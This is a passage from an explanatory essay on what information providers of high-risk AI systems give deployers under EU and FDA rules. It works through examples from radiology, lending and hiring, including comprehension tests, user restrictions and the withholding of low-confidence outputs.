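Schnurr would vary the requirements by sector to account for differences between systems. All providers would supply three categories of information: the system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations; its risks and the conditions that make it perform worse; and whatever deployers need to interpret its output. The first two categories would usually be enough for deployers to interpret the output. A sector's guidelines could also require a readable model or a post-hoc explanation method, but only after an analysis of whether the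 method is feasible, how much it would compromise accuracy or other goals, and whether it would reduce the risk.

This analysis would probably lead to different rules for the three systems. Heat maps are feasible for X-rays, but larger trials have found little benefit from them, so a guideline might instead require error rates by age group and a reliable confidence score. In consumer credit, readable models are often nearly as accurate as black boxes, so a guideline might require lenders to use a readable model or justify using a black box. For hiring tools, a guideline might require a quotation from the CV beside each reason the tool gives.

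Guidelines could also prescribe standard test data, though providers might then tune their systems to the test. Schnurr suggests changing the data over time or testing systems without disclosing the whole dataset. Deployers would also report problems to the provider, who would update the instructions for every customer. If one hospital found that the X-ray reader performed poorly on dark images from a portable machine, the other hospitals would learn about it.

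The main drawback of sector guidelines is fragmentation. A company that sells the same language-model tool to employers and universities might have to test and document it under two sets of guidelines. Regulators would have to keep all the guidelines up to date as the technology changed. Schnurr accepts this drawback but would limit it with some principles common to all sectors. The draft European transparency standard is meant for any sector, so the sector guidelines would have to supplement it.

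Schnurr bases the proposal on the law and existing research, not on a trial in any sector. The proposal also does less to address differences in deployers' skill than differences in systems' complexity. For example, a guideline for radiology would treat a senior radiologist and a junior doctor alike unless it specified what each needs.

### Different information for different roles

In draft guidance on AI in medical devices, published in January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider who needs information, when they need it and what else they will be doing at the time. Its list of users includes purchasers, administrators and maintenance technicians as well as health professionals. For the X-ray reader, the information might come in these layers:

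| Reader | When they need it | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing team | Before signing the contract | Full test results, by age group and X-ray machine |
| Safety team | Before first use and after each update | Instructions for a local test, and a list of changes |
| Doctor | While looking at an image | A warning about young children, shown only when the patient is under six |
| Technician | When the hospital changes its equipment | A list of compatible machines |

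A doctor on a night shift three years after the purchase no longer has to remember a line in the manual, because the warning appears with the image it concerns.

Layering the information mainly helps people with little time or technical training. It doesn't make the model easier to understand. According to the FDA, research shows that people find a digital model card easier to digest when they can open each section as they need it. This is some evidence for the format, but it doesn't show that the format leads to better decisions. The FDA also cautions that telling users about a serious weakness may not be enough to control the risk. If the fracture-detection system misses a third of fractures in young children, the provider may have to stop it from processing their images.

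Designers can find out what each role needs by working with the people in it. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* describes a system for intensive-care coordinators, who decide which patients can move to another ward when beds run out. The developers held a workshop with clinicians, interviewed several and followed one on ward rounds to see how clinicians made these decisions. The developers concluded that hospital managers wanted a system that clinicians would accept and that complied with the law. Clinicians needed explanations that would let them question a prediction, and patients needed correct and fair decisions.

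The resulting system predicts each patient's remaining stay, risk of death and risk of readmission, but does not recommend whom to move. A SHAP heat map shows the five inputs that most affected the predicted stay over the preceding hours. Red marks values that lengthened the predicted stay, and green marks values that shortened it.

This process can fit the information to the clinicians' work, but it can't show that they will interpret it correctly. The developers did not test whether clinicians understood the heat map or noticed bad predictions. They chose between explanation methods using measures such as faithfulness and complexity, which software can calculate without any users. Even data scientists have misread SHAP charts, so clinicians may well misread the heat map.

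### Testing whether deployers understand

Medical device manufacturers already test whether people can use their products safely. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* covers these tests, with appendices on choosing a sample size and analysing the results. A provider of an AI system could test its instructions and explanations in the same way before release.

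The FDA's 2025 draft applies the idea to AI. It recommends that manufacturers show that users can find and understand important information and apply it in clinical decisions. It also warns that explanation tools could "significantly mislead users" unless manufacturers design them well and test them with the intended users. The FDA expects full usability testing when a user's mistake could cause serious harm, and gives manufacturers more choice in other cases. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, said the agency still planned to finalise the draft, according to MedTech Dive.

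*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes similar tests of human oversight for the AI Act. Staff would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the staff noticed faulty outputs and correctly overrode them.

A test of the X-ray reader's instructions might work like this:

1. The provider recruits 60 emergency doctors who match the intended users and had no part in developing the system.
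2. It randomly divides them into three groups. One sees only the system's output, one also gets a 40-page manual, and one gets a one-page card and on-screen warnings instead of the manual.
3. The doctors with written material answer questions that require them to find a fact and apply it, such as whether to rely on the system for a four-year-old.
4. Every doctor reads 50 X-rays with the system's output, at the pace of a busy shift. Ten outputs are wrong, including some errors that the written material doesn't mention.
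5. The researchers score the decisions and interview doctors about any serious mistakes.

The score should reward doctors for telling right outputs from wrong ones. If $F$ is again the share of right outputs they follow and $O$ the share of wrong outputs they override, a simple measure is

$$D=F+O-1$$

A doctor who follows every output scores 0, because $F$ is 1 and $O$ is 0. A doctor who follows 70% of outputs at random also scores 0 on average, because $F$ is 0.7 and $O$ is 0.3. A doctor with perfect judgement scores 1. The test contains more errors than ordinary work so that there are enough to count, and the researchers can adjust for that afterwards. The last row of these invented results assumes the system is right 90% of the time in real use.

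| | Output only | Manual | Card and warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed ($F$) | 95% | 80% | 97% |
| Wrong outputs overridden ($O$) | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| $D$ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Expected accuracy in real use | 88% | 76% | 93% |

The manual made the doctors more suspicious but no better at choosing which outputs to doubt. A doctor who copied every output would be right 90% of the time, and only the group with the card and warnings did better than that.

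Someone would still have to set a pass mark. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL, the FDA's draft might sometimes require manufacturers to compare people using the AI system with people using a similar device without AI. A provider could then pass if doctors did better with the system than without it, and no one would have to decide separately how much understanding is enough.

Each group makes only 200 decisions about wrong outputs, so the 55% in the last column has a margin of error of at least seven percentage points. Doctors who know they are being tested may also be more careful than usual, and seeing errors more often than in normal work may keep them alert. A good result therefore probably overstates how well they would do in practice.

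Langer and colleagues warn that such studies need people trained in experimental methods, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the studies after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining them with checklists, such as by running a study only when a checklist gives no clear answer. A checklist is cheaper, but an auditor could tick an item such as "staff know that they may over-trust the system" without learning whether knowing this changes what they do.

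Compliance methods so far lean towards checklists. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act into specific checks and classifies each as a test or as a control, meaning a review of procedures and safeguards. It classifies all seven of its checks on human oversight as controls, including the check on whether operators can supervise the system and intervene, but it counts checking that a model's confidence scores match its performance as a test. An assessor following this scheme could measure the model carefully without observing anyone use it.

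Comprehension tests address both the complexity of the system and the skill of its users. They work for a scorecard or a neural network, because researchers only need to know which outputs are right, and they measure what users know instead of assuming it. They are harder to run for lending and hiring, where the right answer may never be known. A provider could still plant unambiguous errors, such as an outdated income figure or a forklift licence missing from a CV summary.

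### Restricting who uses a system and when it answers

If a group of users fails the test even with better material, the provider can exclude that group. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the intended users and their training and, where relevant, the qualifications of those who interpret the output. The AI Act is stricter about certain biometric identification systems. Under Article 14, which Langer and colleagues reprint, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

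Such restrictions address skill directly, but a job title is a rough guide to it. In the 2021 experiment with chest X-rays, radiologists followed about half of the wrong advice. A hospital might do better to let anyone who passes a test on the system use it, whatever their title.

A provider can also have the system withhold uncertain outputs. The X-ray reader could return no answer when its confidence falls below a set level and leave the image to the doctor, who then doesn't have to recognize the output as unreliable. The method works for complex models as well as simple ones, provided that their confidence is lower when they are more likely to be wrong.

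Withholding outputs can make a system look better than it is. The FDA imagines two phone-based devices that detect a skin disease with the same diagnostic model. One rejects more photographs as low quality and appears more accurate, because some of the rejected photographs are good pictures of difficult cases.

Suppose the model would be right on 900 of 1,000 photographs. The less strict device gives a result for every photograph and is 90% accurate. The stricter one rejects 200 photographs, including 60 of the 100 that the model would get wrong, so it is right on 760 of the remaining 800, or 95%. The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and calculating a worst case that counts them all as errors, which here gives 76%. If a dermatologist reads the rejected photographs and gets 170 right, patients receive 930 correct results in total, but in a clinic without a dermatologist,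 200 patients get no result.

Either kind of restriction could therefore leave small organisations without useful systems, because they have fewer specialists to meet a competence rule or handle the withheld cases. Langer and colleagues add that unclear standards may discourage small businesses that can't afford a compliance department. Schnurr argues for keeping barriers to new AI systems low unless known or foreseeable risks justify stricter requirements.

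The best reply is that a small deployer can do as much harm to a person as a large one. A wrongly rejected candidate loses a job whether the employer is a ten-person firm or a bank. The firm could pay an outside recruiter to review the rankings for a single vacancy instead of employing a specialist. The provider can spread the cost of comprehension tests over all its customers. It could also sell small firms a simpler product that finds each applicant's licences and experience, quotes the relevant lines of the CV and leaves the ranking to the owner.

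This reply is less convincing for a rural hospital with no radiologist at night, because its patients can't wait for one. There, a rule based on qualifications could do more harm than the system. It would be better to test junior doctors with and without the X-ray reader. If they find more fractures with it and don't raise many more false alarms, restricting it to radiologists would leave some patients untreated. If they do no better with it, the hospital would lose little by not using it.
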